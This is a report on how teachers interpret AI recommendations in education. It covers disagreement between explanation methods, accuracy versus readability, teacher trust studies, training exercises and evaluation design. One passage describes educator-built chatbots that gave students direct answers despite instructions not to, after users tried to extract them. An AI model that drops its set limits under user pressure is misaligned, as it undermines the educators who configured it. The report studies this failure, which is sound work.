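If explanation methods report what a model did, their explanations of the same prediction should roughly agree. Swamy and colleagues tested whether they do, using records from five online university courses. They trained a neural network for each course to predict who would pass, chose 100 students per course, and explained the same predictions with LIME, two versions of SHAP and two counterfactual methods, DiCE and CEM.

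The similarity between explanations depended much more on the method than on the course. For example, a SHAP explanation from a signal-processing course was more like a SHAP explanation from a course on African cities than a LIME explanation of the same signal-processing students. The two versions of SHAP produced nearly matching explanations, as they should, and DiCE's were fairly close to them. LIME's explanations were very different from all the others.

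In one signal-processing course, the methods' top-five lists together contained 13 different inputs. Perfect agreement would have given five, and complete disagreement 25. LIME placed all the importance on the second half of the course, while CEM also picked out behaviour in the first week. A tutor using the CEM list might therefore contact students earlier than one using the LIME list.

Explanation methods can even disagree about whether a behaviour counts for or against a student. In the later study, *Trusting the Explainers*, Swamy and colleagues found that LIME counted starting quizzes early in a student's favour, while SHAP counted it against them.

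Part of the disagreement is legitimate because the methods compute different things. DiCE searches for a small change that would reverse the prediction, while SHAP averages the effect of each input over many combinations. An input could have a large average effect without being the easiest one to change. But a teacher who sees a list headed "Reasons for this score" cannot tell which of these it shows.

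It is also hard to tell which method is right. Swamy and colleagues checked three of them against the structure of a course in which each week's material built on particular earlier weeks. For the week 5 assignment, all three methods gave some importance to students' work in week 4, which taught the skills they needed. For week 9, LIME missed the earlier weeks that the material built on. This check is sensible, but it shows only whether an explanation fits the course, and the model may have used other information to make its prediction.

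All of these students were adults in online courses, and the models were neural networks trained on thousands of clicks. A district with a simple model of attendance and marks can avoid much of the problem by showing how much each factor contributes in the formula. If it buys an opaque model, it should at least ask the vendor which explanation method it uses and whether a second method produces similar reasons.

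### The cost of readability in a maths recommender

Readable models avoid these disagreements, but they can be less accurate. Dai, Flanagan and Ogata (2025), in *What’s more important when developing math recommender systems*, compared three models on a year of maths quizzes from 270 first-year students at a Japanese high school. Each model predicted how students would do on quizzes it had no results for.

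The readable model estimates how well a student understands each concept in a quiz, then combines those estimates to predict whether the student will solve it. It gave one invented student a 20% chance of solving a quiz because it estimated his understanding at 0.28 for inequalities and 0.18 for parabolas. He could trace the inequalities estimate to two earlier quizzes, one he got wrong and one he solved on his second attempt.

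The opaque model derives its own hidden factors from all the students' results. Its explanation labels them "factor 1" and "factor 2" and includes the sentence "Unfortunately, I don't know what exactly they are." A third model combines the two approaches.

| Model | How often it ranks a mostly right result above a mostly wrong one | Typical error in the estimated success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | 64% | 0.51 |
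| Combined (best version) | 69% | 0.46 |
| Opaque (best version) | 80% | 0.38 |

The readable model was only modestly useful, since guessing would rank the results correctly 50% of the time. Its estimates of success were even less useful, given that answering "50%" for every quiz would produce a typical error of at most 0.5. The student could therefore follow every step of the calculation and still learn almost nothing about his chances.

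This doesn't refute Rudin's view that readable models are often as accurate as opaque ones, because she was writing about tables of meaningful facts. Here, about 96% of possible student-quiz pairs had no result, and the readable model made no estimate for concepts a student hadn't met. Software also chose the concepts by counting words in the quizzes and their solutions. Maths teachers could probably choose better ones, which might narrow the gap. Still, a school can't assume that a readable recommender is accurate enough, and should ask for both kinds of figures.

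Dai and colleagues also surveyed people about the explanations and found that how well people understood a model did not predict whether they wanted to use it or thought it would help them learn maths. However, they analysed only 12 answers, all from university graduates imagining themselves as students.

### Understanding, trust and acceptance

Studies with teachers often measure whether an explanation leads them to understand, trust or accept a recommendation. Feldman-Maggor, Cukurova and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Explainable AI on Teachers’ Trust and Acceptance*, studied 41 working chemistry teachers, each of whom saw several kinds of explanation. Teachers who understood a recommendation better also tended to trust it more and to accept it. The teachers understood explanations in terms of the subject better than those in terms of data.

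A subject explanation might be that a student confuses atoms with ions, while a data explanation might be that her answers resemble those of a certain group. The subject explanation gives a chemistry teacher something to look for in the student's work. Acceptance also depended on two things that no explanation can change, teachers' views about teaching and whether the tool would reduce their workload.

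These results are a good reason to write explanations in the language of the subject. They don't show that the teachers decided better, because trust and acceptance can rise for wrong recommendations too. Suppose 70 of 100 recommendations are right and a teacher accepts 60% of them, whether they are right or wrong. If a new explanation raises this to 80%, she accepts 14 more right recommendations and 6 more wrong ones. A vendor could truthfully report that acceptance had risen by a third, although she was no better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones.

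The correlation also does not show the direction of causation. Understanding may produce trust, but a teacher who already trusts the software might be quicker to feel that she understands it.

Teachers sometimes judge a recommendation without any explanation, by looking at what it recommends. *Teacher-centric educational recommender systems in K12 practice* (Bhatt, Verbert and Van Den Noortgate, 2025), a study from KU Leuven in Belgium, followed six Flemish teachers who used a system that suggested exercises and whole lessons for their classes. The teachers talked through their choices while they planned a short lesson, then prepared three more and gave interviews.

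The teachers mostly built their own lessons and took single activities from the suggestions. They repeatedly opened an item, looked through it and closed it. They gave the quality of the recommendations an average rating of 2.9 out of 5, and mainly complained that the level was often wrong, though the topic was usually right.

This may be partly because the system estimates how likely each student is to open an activity, then averages the estimates over the class. An activity that many students would open doesn't necessarily suit them, and in a class with a wide range of ability, an average can fail to fit any student. A teacher who knew how the system worked could have answered the first of the six questions, what the output measures, and would have known to check the level herself.

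The same teachers rated their intention to use the system 5.1 out of 7, even though they said in interviews that it didn't help their teaching much. Two of them were satisfied mainly because they saw it as a promising start. A school that surveyed only their willingness to use the system would have judged it much more favourably than one that watched them plan a lesson. The six teachers were volunteers already interested in personalised learning, so these findings may not hold for others.

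Several of them wanted control more than variety. One asked to choose the level and subject of the suggestions. The system could show up to 50 items, but another said that 20 were already too many.

### Educators who preferred a wrong explanation

In *Trusting the Explainers*, Swamy and colleagues tested whether educators could recognise a bad explanation. After five pilot interviews, they interviewed 21 university teachers of science, engineering or computing. For each of two courses, the teachers first chose the behaviours they thought best separated students who passed from those who failed. They then saw three unlabelled explanations for each course and picked the one they agreed with most.

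Two of the explanations came from LIME and SHAP. The researchers deliberately made the third inaccurate by switching some inputs from signs of passing to signs of failing.

| Course | Chose SHAP | Chose LIME | Chose the spoiled explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, flipped classroom | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Programming, online | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Numerical analysis, online | 6 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 5 of 11 |
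| Geomatics, online | 0 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 2 of 11 |

Altogether, they chose the spoiled explanation 12 times out of 42 (29%). Choosing at random would have given 33%. Only three of the 21 chose the same method for both their courses.

Swamy and colleagues suggest that the educators picked whichever explanation best matched what they already believed about students. This is reasonable when someone has no other basis for choosing, but it means the explanation can't correct a mistaken belief. A teacher who is convinced that hard work decides everything will trust the explanation that ranks effort highest, and will become more convinced as a result.

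The study can't show how often the educators were right, because nobody knew whether LIME or SHAP described the model correctly. The study was also small, and the educators weren't school teachers. But they had more technical training than most school teachers, and they still had trouble spotting an explanation with deliberately added errors.

Even so, 18 of the 21 could suggest at least one way to improve a course after seeing which behaviours mattered more in one version than in another. Many proposed reordering the material or spreading problems more evenly over the weeks. Explanations can evidently give educators ideas, but the interviews didn't test whether those changes would help students.

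### When explanations change people's minds

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) also measured correctness in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, using the records of real Portuguese university students. They asked 283 people online, with no special expertise, to predict which students had dropped out. Each person judged 15 students, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final decision. The AI was right about 11 of the 15.

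People were right 65.5% of the time on their own and 72.3% after seeing the AI's suggestion. The AI alone was right 73% of the time, so they would have done about as well by copying it.

When people disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer in 48% of the cases where it was right and 34% where it was wrong, so they could tell good advice from bad to some extent. But the form of the explanation had a large effect on switching. Some people saw the important facts highlighted in the student's record, while others saw the same kind of information as a bar chart or as text. Compared with no explanation, the odds of switching were about five times as high with the chart and six and a half times as high with the text. Highlighting had no clear effect.

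The text was especially persuasive to people with no experience of AI. They switched to the AI's answer 77% of the time when it was right and 73% of the time when it was wrong, so the text did almost nothing to help them tell right answers from wrong ones. People with experience switched 51% of the time when the AI was right and 37% when it was wrong. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that tutors followed wrong advice more often when it came with written reasons.

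The size of these effects is uncertain. The odds for text could plausibly be 2 to 22 times as high, and the researchers looked for patterns in the data after their original plan failed. They also collected the text and chart results in a later round with a different AI, so the format may not explain the whole difference.

The researchers' plan failed because most people didn't read the explanations. The researchers hid an instruction in one explanation telling people to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of those who had passed an ordinary attention check missed it. The instruction came with an easy case in which the AI's suggestion matched everyone's answer, and people generally spent about half as long on suggestions that matched their own first answer.

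Explanations can fail to help when the teacher and the software make the same mistake. If both judge that a quiet student with good marks is safe, the teacher has little reason to read the explanation and may miss a line about a sudden run of absences. A better explanation wouldn't fix this, but a random audit would include some of these cases.

### Showing the evidence

A teacher can also check a recommendation against the material behind it. In an online study, Warren and colleagues asked 208 people to fact-check eight claims with an AI that was right about half of them. Everyone could click to open the two documents the AI had used. One group also saw reasons for the AI's verdict, another saw reasons for its uncertainty, and a third saw only the verdict and the AI's certainty as a percentage. People then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

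| | Reasons for verdict | Reasons for uncertainty | No reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the AI's verdict when it was right | 76% | 71% | 73% |
| Used the AI's verdict when it was wrong | 39% | 32% | 36% |
| Opened all the documents | 57% | 55% | 83% |

The differences in how often people used the verdict were too small to distinguish from chance, but those who got written reasons were much less likely to open every document. A summary saves time, but people may rely on it instead of checking the documents. People said they had used the documents in 68% of their decisions, more than any other source of information.

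They also used the AI's verdict more often when its stated certainty was high (63% of the time) than when it was low (47%). In this experiment that was a mistake, because the researchers had chosen the claims so that the AI was right equally often at both levels.

Since all three groups had the documents, the experiment can't show what difference the documents made. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people followed fewer wrong answers when a language model listed its sources, although they opened a source only 22–28% of the time. In the new experiment, almost everyone opened at least some of the documents. One likely reason is that the documents appeared on the same screen rather than behind links to other websites.

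Schools can cheaply show teachers the original records alongside an AI tool's output. A dropout flag could open the dated attendance register and the gradebook beside the score, and a marking tool could show the full essay next to its comments. Many teachers won't look at these records if they have to open another program with a separate password.

The evidence in an explanation needs checking too. Some of Warren and colleagues' participants trusted documents more when they contained statistics, even though nobody had told them where the documents came from. A teacher could likewise trust an explanation because it cites "20 absences", even if eight of those absences were for an orchestra trip.

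## How to train educators to interpret AI recommendations

Most people in the experiments on AI advice hadn't practised judging it, so their poor results don't prove that teachers can't learn to do it. The tutors in Chen's study had just completed a lesson, but it was about praise and didn't teach them when to doubt the AI. Training can't replace time or authority, but it may help a teacher who has both and doesn't know what to look for.

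### Tool training, AI literacy and practice in judging outputs

Tool training shows a counsellor how to log in to the early-warning system and sort and print the list. A course in general AI literacy teaches her that models learn from past data, that the data can be biased, and that she shouldn't paste students' names into a chatbot. When she practises judging outputs, she decides whether to accept particular scores, marks or drafts, then finds out whether she was right.

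Only practice in interpreting figures, with correction, deals directly with mistakes about students. A counsellor who knows the software well and can explain biased data may still hear that a system "catches 70% of dropouts" and tell a mother that her flagged daughter has a 70% chance of dropping out. The counsellor will probably keep making this mistake until someone gives her a number, hears her interpretation and corrects it.

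She needs the other kinds of training too, because she can't check the attendance register if she can't find it in the software. In Spillner and colleagues' dropout experiment, people with some experience of AI were also better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, though other differences between them and the rest of the participants may explain this.

Peetz Stephens reports that Daniella McNamara of Arizona State University wants districts to establish a "baseline literacy" and let teachers experiment with AI, which she compares to learning to ride a bike. But unlike a beginner who wobbles or falls off a bike, a teacher who accepts a wrong essay mark from an AI gets no immediate sign of the mistake, so experience alone may teach her very little.

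### What three frameworks expect of teachers

UNESCO's *AI Competency Framework for Teachers* (2024) lists 15 competencies, one for each of five dimensions at three levels (Acquire, Deepen and Create). The dimensions are a human-centred mindset, ethics, AI foundations and applications, AI pedagogy, and professional learning. The human-centred mindset comes closest to judging outputs, since it covers human agency and accountability. But it is a broad aim, and a teacher could explain well why people should stay in charge of AI without being able to spot a mark that an AI got wrong.

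Bellas and colleagues want teachers to distinguish a global explanation, which describes how a system behaves in general, from a local one, which covers a single output. This distinction would help a teacher who reads that "attendance is the most important factor" and assumes that attendance explains one student's score. Teachers should also know whether an explanation is complete or selective, and whether it shows why one result occurred instead of another.

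Most of the activities Bellas and colleagues suggest are lessons for students. In one, children write rules for sorting pictures of monkeys into good and bad, then watch the rules fail on new pictures. In another, students train an image classifier with 100 pictures of apples but only 10 for bananas and oranges. Teachers could learn from these activities how errors arise, but they wouldn't practise making a decision about a student.

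The European Commission's *Guidelines on the ethical use of artificial intelligence and data* (2026) are the closest to teachers' daily work. They give questions for teachers and schools to ask, and apply them to 11 scenarios, including a tool that suggests essay scores and one that flags possible learning difficulties. The Commission launched the guidelines on 5 March 2026, according to *European Commission publishes new Digital Education Guidelines* (2026) by ETUCE, which represents European teachers' unions and contributed to the expert group. The guidelines are non-binding, and the date they give for the EU's duties on high-risk AI, 2 August 2026, is no longer current.

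The European Commission says that teachers may not need to understand how a tool works as long as they can ask relevant questions about it. One of its questions is "Can I detect if the AI has made a mistake or an inappropriate suggestion?" This is a good question, but a teacher can't answer it just by thinking about it, because she doesn't know about the mistakes she misses. If she misses most of them, she may well still answer yes. A trainer would have to show her some outputs with known mistakes and count how many she finds.

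### How many teachers have had training, and in what

About two thirds of 852 American educators surveyed between August and October 2026 had attended at least one training session on using AI in their work, up from 56% a year earlier, according to Education Week's *Teachers Pinpoint What's Missing in Professional Development About AI* (2026). In a survey of 590 teachers over the same period, 62% used AI tools in their classrooms (Education Week, *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next*, 2026). The survey on training also included administrators and counted people who had attended only one session, so the similar figures don't show that the teachers who use AI are the ones who have had training.

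Lance Barasch, a maths teacher who trains his colleagues in Dallas, told Education Week that his sessions are voluntary, so few people come. Those who get the most training tend to know something about AI already or to be open to using it. If other districts are similar, training won't have reached many sceptics, or teachers who don't realise that the red dot on their screen comes from AI.

The surveys provide much less information about what teachers learned. Education Week asked about *using* AI, and the largest American programme has the same emphasis. The American Federation of Teachers, a union, and several major AI developers aim to train 400,000 teachers to use AI in the classroom, according to Vilcarino (2026) in *Educators Feel Confident They Can Teach About AI. What Do Parents Think?*. Klein (2026) reports in *AI Raises Big Questions for the Future of Teacher Education* that most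 teacher-education programmes now offer at least some instruction on AI, but "some instruction" could mean anything from one lecture to a full course.

Pearson's *Teacher confidence in AI grows, but call for more training* (2026) reports that 53% of UK schoolteachers said more training on using AI would help. Pearson sells educational products, so it has an interest in this result. The survey was mainly about how teachers support students who use AI, so it doesn't show how many teachers have ever practised judging a risk score or a suggested mark. The number is probably small.

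Jaime Moss, a science teacher in West Virginia who is studying AI training for her doctorate, found that teachers want time to try things out and compare notes with colleagues. "Teachers don't want another demonstration of what AI can do," she told Education Week. She also thinks one session isn't enough. There is some evidence that practice works better than demonstrations, which teachers' preferences alone wouldn't show.

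### A programme that raised teachers' trust

The best-known study of this kind of training is *Teachers' Trust in AI-Powered Educational Technology and a Professional Development Program to Improve It* (Nazaretsky, Ariely and colleagues, 2022). Science teachers worked with AI-Grader, a tool that assesses students' answers, using both invented and real data. The programme explained how the AI reaches decisions compared with how human experts do, and how it could add to teachers' work without replacing them. The researchers analysed the teachers' discussions and concluded that such explanations can reduce teachers' concerns and increase their trust.

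As with Feldman-Maggor and colleagues' chemistry teachers, more trust doesn't mean better judgement. The study didn't establish whether the teachers got better at telling right marks from wrong ones, so it only weakly supports the training schools need.

Comparing the AI with human experts is worth including in training. In 2021, Nazaretsky and colleagues found that teachers expected AI to be absolutely correct even when it marked open-ended answers, on which experts disagree. Teachers were also reluctant to accept recommendations that contradicted what they already knew about their students. Training can address both problems by showing teachers how far experts differ and by including cases where the AI is right and the teacher's first opinion is wrong.

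Nazaretsky's programme explained the AI to teachers, but Berger and colleagues' analysis suggested that practice with feedback may matter more. In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argued that people develop reliable intuitions only where events follow regular patterns and people have a chance to learn those patterns. A trainer can give counsellors that chance without waiting years for outcomes by using former students' records with the names removed.

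No good trials seem to have randomly assigned schoolteachers to such practice and then counted their mistakes. The exercises below are therefore based on the mistakes that training should prevent, and on research from other fields where it exists.

### Turning a percentage into a number of children

Suppose a school uses an AI tool to screen first-graders for reading disorders. A trainer tells the teachers that 5% of children have a disorder, and that the tool flags 80% of those children and 10% of the rest. She asks them to write down how likely a flagged child is to have a disorder. Some will write 80%, which is the share of affected children that the tool flags.

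The teachers then represent 400 children on squared paper. Twenty have a disorder, and the tool flags 16 of them. It also flags 38 of the other 380, so only 16 of the 54 flags, or 30%, are right. The trainer gives this answer as soon as everyone has finished, then sets a second problem that anyone who has only memorised "30%" will get wrong. The same tool now screens 400 children whom teachers have already referred, and 80 of them have a disorder. It flags 64 of those 80 and 32 of the others, so 67% of its flags are right.

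Psychologists call such counts natural frequencies. McDowell and Jacobs combined earlier studies in 2017 and found that about 24% of people solved problems of this type when they saw counts, compared with 4% when they saw percentages. Because three quarters of people still failed with counts, teachers should also practise making the counts themselves. Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer taught people to do this in under two hours, and in 2001 they reported that the skill lasted better than a formula for combining the percentages.

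Teachers should practise reading a single risk score as a frequency, so that 0.45 means about 45 students in 100. They should also learn to ask how many students with similar scores left their own district last year.

### Seeing the tool get things wrong

Each tool has its own typical failures, and a general warning that "AI can make mistakes" doesn't help a teacher find them. Training can instead use 24 outputs from the software her school has bought, 16 right and eight wrong. A marking tool's errors might include a mark on the wrong scale or a deduction for something that isn't in the marking scheme, as in the Washington pilot. An early-warning system might have counted a school trip as absence. A draft support plan might cite a study that doesn't exist or offer a service the school doesn't provide.

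The teacher accepts or rejects each output, and the trainer immediately tells her whether she was right and where the mistake was visible. This targets the habit of approving anything that looks plausible.

Letting trainees experience an AI's errors seems to work better than warning them about errors. In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey reported an experiment in which 24 people ran a simulated industrial process with help from an automated adviser. Those who had seen the adviser make mistakes during training later checked more information before following its advice, though they still didn't check everything. The experiment was small and didn't involve schools.

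The exercise could also make teachers too suspicious. If one in three outputs is wrong in training but only one in twenty is wrong in real use, a teacher may start to reject correct ones. The trainer should tell her the real error rate, if the school knows it, and count the correct outputs she rejects as well as the wrong ones she accepts. The school will also need new examples when the vendor changes the software.

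### A suggested essay mark, step by step

In this exercise, teachers record their own view of a 400-word student essay before they see the AI's. The essay is about whether the railway made a town grow, and the class had a pack of historical sources to use as evidence.

1. The teacher reads the essay with the marking scheme beside her and no AI output. She gives it 12 out of 20 and notes that one of its figures has no source.
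2. The software shows its suggestion of 15, with a comment that praises the student's "precise figures".
3. She compares the marks for each criterion. Two of the three marks' difference come from evidence and one from argument, so she rereads those parts first.
4. She checks the figures against the source pack. The essay says the town grew to 40,000 people, but the source says 14,000. She lowers her mark for evidence to 3 and keeps her mark for argument.
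5. She records a final mark of 11 and writes: "Evidence 3, not 6. The population figure is wrong and another figure has no source."
6. The trainer shows her the mark that two experienced teachers agreed on, and their reasons.

| | Argument (of 8) | Evidence (of 8) | Clarity (of 4) | Total (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's first mark | 5 | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Software's suggestion | 6 | 6 | 3 | 15 |
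| Teacher's final mark | 5 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Experienced teachers' agreed mark | 5 | 3 | 3 | 11 |

The trainer should say that the experienced teachers first gave the essay 10 and 12. Any mark in that range is reasonable, but 15 isn't. The software had given the essay credit for containing figures without checking whether they were true.

If the teacher had finished on 14, the feedback would show that she had moved two of the three marks towards the software and away from the experienced teachers. The trainer could then ask which sentence in the essay had earned the extra two marks. If she couldn't point to one, the suggestion alone had probably changed her mind, which is the "unintentional steering" that Jisc warned about.

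The next essay should be one that the teacher marks wrongly. For example, she gives an untidy essay 9, but the software suggests 13, and the experienced teachers also gave it 13 because of a good argument in the last paragraph that she overlooked. She should then change her mark. Without essays like this, she might learn only to stick to her first opinion.

A session could use ten essays, with reasonable AI suggestions for six and bad ones for four. Reading them once would take about 17 minutes, so 90 minutes should leave enough time for comparisons and discussion.

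### Finding new evidence and giving a reason

A teacher checking whether software was right to flag a student may look first at evidence the software has already used. In one exercise, a teacher gets a boy's dropout risk score, a list of the inputs used to calculate it, and five sealed envelopes. The envelopes contain his marks from last year, a note from his maths teacher, the attendance office's comments, a summary of a talk with him, and his previous school's report. She can open only two, and before she does, she writes down what would make her more or less worried about him.

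If the trainee opens the student's marks from last year, the trainer points out that they add no new information because the score already includes them. In the attendance comments, she reads that the student's bus route changed and that the office recorded him as absent when he was late. When she talks to him, she learns that he has been offered a full-time job. Because one finding is a reason to lower the estimate and the other is a reason to raise it, it is harder for her to pick only the evidence that fits her existing opinion of him.

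Educators should also look for students who are missing from the data. *How is AI Disrupting Teachers’ Roles in Low- and Middle-Income Countries?* (Adam and Lester, 2026) describes a Kenyan programme called EIDU, which combines learning software with lesson plans and dashboards for teachers. A trial with 1,955 children in 291 pre-primary schools found an effect of 0.53 standard deviations, which is large for education. But researchers who studied how classrooms used EIDU warned that fast learners might use the devices more often, which would leave the dashboard with less data on the children who most needed help.

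Adam and Lester conclude that effective programmes in Kenya and India had teachers assign tasks, interpret dashboards and adjust their lessons. This suggests that interpretation is worth teaching, but the trials tested whole programmes, so they can't show whether teachers' reading of the dashboards caused the gains.

Once the teacher has her evidence, she practises overriding recommendations. For each of eight placement recommendations, she writes one sentence that gives a fact, its source and why it changes the result. "He passed the readiness test on 12 May, after the software's data ended" is acceptable, but "He isn't ready for algebra" is not. A colleague who hasn't seen the file reads the sentence and says whether it would persuade him. The trainer then shows how students with similar records did in the course.

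The exercise targets overrides based on a feeling, but it should also require educators to give a reason when they agree with the AI. Bellas and colleagues suggest something similar for student teachers, who use AI to plan a course and then explain which suggestions they adopted or rejected. In their version, nobody tells the student teachers whether they rejected the right suggestions, but a trainer could easily add this feedback.

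### Explaining the decision to a family

In a role-play exercise, one teacher plays a parent and a second explains why the school has offered the parent's daughter extra reading lessons. The "parent" hasn't seen the file and has a card with four questions to ask: Did a computer decide this? What did it look at? Could it be wrong? Who can change it? The second teacher has three minutes and can't use words such as "algorithm" or "model".

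Afterwards, the "parent" writes down what she understood, and the pair compare it with the file. If she wrote that her daughter has a reading disorder, the teacher made a screening result sound like a diagnosis. If she wrote that the teacher decided alone, the teacher left out the software's role. These mistakes are easy to make when trying to be kind, and the teacher may not notice them in her own explanation. The Commission asks schools whether they have procedures for explaining AI-supported decisions to parents in non-technical language, and this exercise would show whether a school's procedure works.

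### What heads, counsellors and admissions staff need in addition

Head teachers make some decisions, such as where to set the threshold for flagging students, that they can't learn to make by reviewing individual flags. In an exercise for heads, 40 of a school's 400 students will leave early, and the counsellor can meet 40 students this term. A lower threshold flags 60 students, including 24 of those who will leave early, while a higher one flags 30, including 17 who will.

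With the lower threshold, 20 flagged students have to wait, and the system misses 16 students who later leave. With the higher one, it misses 23, but the counsellor has ten free appointments for students referred by teachers. Neither threshold is the single correct choice. The head has to write down which students will go without help and who will look for them. The trainer then shows her how many of the students who later left would have been found through teachers' referrals. This should correct the belief that the software's default setting is a technical matter.

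Counsellors also need to judge lists of options. In one of the Commission's scenarios, a guidance tool matches a student's interests and academic background with courses, and a counsellor reviews the suggestions with the student. A counsellor could practise by running the tool several times for an invented student, then several more times with only the first name changed from Daniel to Amina. If Daniel consistently gets medicine and Amina gets nursing, the name is affecting the suggestions. Even if the lists match, she should look for suitable courses missing from both, because the student may not know to ask about them.

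Admissions staff have to avoid being swayed by the order of a ranked list. A trainer can give two groups of staff the same files but, for one group, swap the software's ranks within several pairs of similar applicants. If each group tends to prefer the higher-ranked applicant, the ranks are influencing their decisions more than the files are. Staff can see this within an hour, and should then practise reading applications near the cut-off without the ranks.

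### Whether training shifts responsibility onto teachers

Training gives a school an excuse to blame teachers. Once a teacher is certified to judge AI outputs, a head can treat every mistake she misses as her failure, even if the vendor sold a poor tool and the district gave her five seconds for each essay. Some of the European Commission's questions for teachers are already too much for one person to answer. For example, a teacher is supposed to consider whether she can assess a tool's fairness to different groups of students. With 28 students, four of whom are still learning the language, she can't tell whether the tool is biased or its errors are due to chance.

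Bellas and colleagues say that companies, suppliers and policy-makers share responsibility for building explainability into AI systems. Yet their closing list of recommendations includes actions for educators, school leaders and policy-makers, but none for companies.

The objection is also right that improving the tool may reduce mistakes more than training teachers would. Suppose a marking tool makes 100 mistakes a term and untrained teachers catch 25, leaving 75. If training raises the number they catch to 40, 60 remain. If the vendor instead halves the tool's mistakes to 50 and untrained teachers still catch a quarter, about 38 remain.

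Teachers still need training despite these problems, because students will get wrong marks and misleading flags while everyone waits for a better tool. But the training should meet some conditions. The employer should provide it in paid working time, and EU schools could count it towards their duty to support staff's AI literacy. The vendor should supply real examples of its tool's failures, since it probably knows them best. It shouldn't choose the exercises alone, because a company that wants teachers to use its product has little reason to teach them when to reject it.

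If most teachers in a trained group miss the same mistake by an AI tool, the school should raise it with the vendor rather than blame the teachers. It should also stop using the tool for that task until the vendor fixes the mistake.

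## How to tell whether the training works

Training in judging AI recommendations works if teachers who take it then make better decisions than similar teachers who don't. Evaluators more often ask teachers how they liked the course or how they now feel about AI, because a questionnaire takes ten minutes and doesn't require working out which decisions are right. But teachers can give more positive answers even if their decisions have got worse.

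### Satisfaction, confidence and trust

Teachers can be satisfied with a course that does little for their work. Paris, Labetoulle and colleagues' *Comparative European Evaluation Report* (2024) evaluated AI4T, a project that trained teachers in five European countries. About 80% of the French teachers were satisfied with its online course, but only 31% were satisfied with the training's practical value for their work. Even a course that teachers find practical may teach the wrong thing, such as how to approve suggested marks faster.

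Teachers' ratings of their own AI skills are a poor measure of what they know about AI. In *How to Assess AI Literacy*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) asked 288 Taiwanese teachers and student teachers to rate their AI skills and answer multiple-choice questions about AI. The correlations between ratings and scores ranged from 0.07 to 0.24, so ratings accounted for at most about 6% of the variation in scores. Of the 186 people who had studied AI literacy before, 75 rated themselves slightly above average but scored average or below. In the results, this overestimation appears only among people with earlier training, although the discussion describes the pattern less consistently. Courses may raise confidence more than knowledge, but confident people may also be more likely to sign up.

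Trust scores can mislead even more, because a good course may need to lower them. Dennison, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Shiksha Copilot*, studied an AI lesson-planning tool in government schools in Karnataka, India. Teachers rated their agreement with a series of statements from 1 to 7, including these two:

- "I trust AI recommendations as much as I trust recommendations from a fellow teacher."
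- "The more data an AI tool has, the more I will trust its insights."

If a course moves a teacher from 4 to 6 on both statements, her trust score rises, but she may now accept a wrong essay mark that she would have questioned a month earlier. A teacher who had learned more might give the second statement a lower rating, because even a dropout model built on 100,000 student records can count an orchestra trip as eight absences. Another statement is about whether she will trust a tool more as she understands better how it makes decisions, but she should trust it less if she finds out that it marks essays by length.

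In the study by Dennison and colleagues, average trust barely rose, from 5.41 to 5.45. Over the same months, the share of teachers who had never used ChatGPT fell from over 43% to 11%. The study examined how teachers worked with the tool but didn't test whether they caught its mistakes, so neither figure shows whether the teachers' judgement changed.

### Better outcomes, from weakest to strongest

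A teacher's understanding of the system's output is the weakest outcome worth measuring. An evaluator can show her a risk score of 0.45 and ask what it measures, what the system left out and how she would check it. A teacher who can't answer will probably make bad decisions, but correct answers don't guarantee that she will check scores in practice.

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior*, found a gap of this kind among 87 college and university educators. The educators took an online course on AI's limits, writing instructions for chatbots and evaluating the results, then built 214 chatbots. Some chatbots later gave users answers they were supposed to work out themselves. In 92% of these failures, the educator had instructed the chatbot not to give direct answers. Users tried to get answers out of eight chatbots, only two of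 which the educators had tested for this. The educators evidently knew about the risk, but most hadn't checked whether their instruction worked.

Teachers' decisions on cases with known answers are stronger evidence of whether the training works. Each teacher sees a set of recommendations, some right and some wrong, and accepts or rejects each one. *AI Misconception and Adoption Among Indonesian K-12 Teachers* (2026) makes a partly similar proposal, that training should require teachers to complete real tasks and document how they checked the AI's output. This documentation shows that a teacher checked, but an evaluator needs an answer key to learn whether her checks find the errors.

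A test still shows her at her best, since she has time to think and knows someone is watching. To check her *decisions in real work*, the evaluator can use random audits or planted errors. If she does well on the test but badly in real work, the school should look at her workload before it books another course.

*Effects on students* matter most and are the hardest to trace to a course. An evaluator could ask whether final marks became more accurate or whether more struggling students got suitable help. The evaluator should also check these results for each group of students, because they can improve on average but get worse for one group. Suppose training cuts wrong marks on 200 essays from 30 to 20. Wrong marks might fall from 24 to 12 among 160 fluent writers but rise from 6 to 8 among 40 students still learning the language.

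A trial of an AI teaching assistant gives a reason to look at results by group, although it did not test training. According to FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds*, students felt less motivated when their teachers had the assistant, and exam scores fell among students whose teachers were already weaker. Kirschner, in *Efficient ≠ Good*, discusses what seems to be the same trial and notes that it lasted only one semester and that its exams had ceiling effects (too many students scored near the top for the exams to distinguish them well).

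### Forty cases before and after training

In a hypothetical test, a teacher makes 40 yes-or-no decisions with AI advice that is correct on 30 of them. She is right when she follows correct advice or rejects wrong advice.

| | Right advice followed (of 30) | Wrong advice followed (of 10) | Correct decisions (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27 | 8 | 29 |
| After good training | 24 | 3 | 31 |
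| After training that teaches only suspicion | 18 | 1 | 27 |
| AI alone | 30 | 10 | 30 |

Before training, the teacher does slightly worse than she would by copying the AI. Good training leads her to reject five more wrong recommendations and three more right ones, a net gain of two, which puts her one ahead of the AI. After the course in suspicion, she rejects nine of the ten wrong recommendations but also 12 right ones, so she does worse than both the AI and her own results before the course.

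If the test had contained only wrong recommendations, the course in suspicion would have looked best, with nine caught against seven. No training would probably have looked best on a trust questionnaire. An evaluator therefore has to include correct recommendations in the test and report how often people accept wrong recommendations and reject correct ones, alongside the total.

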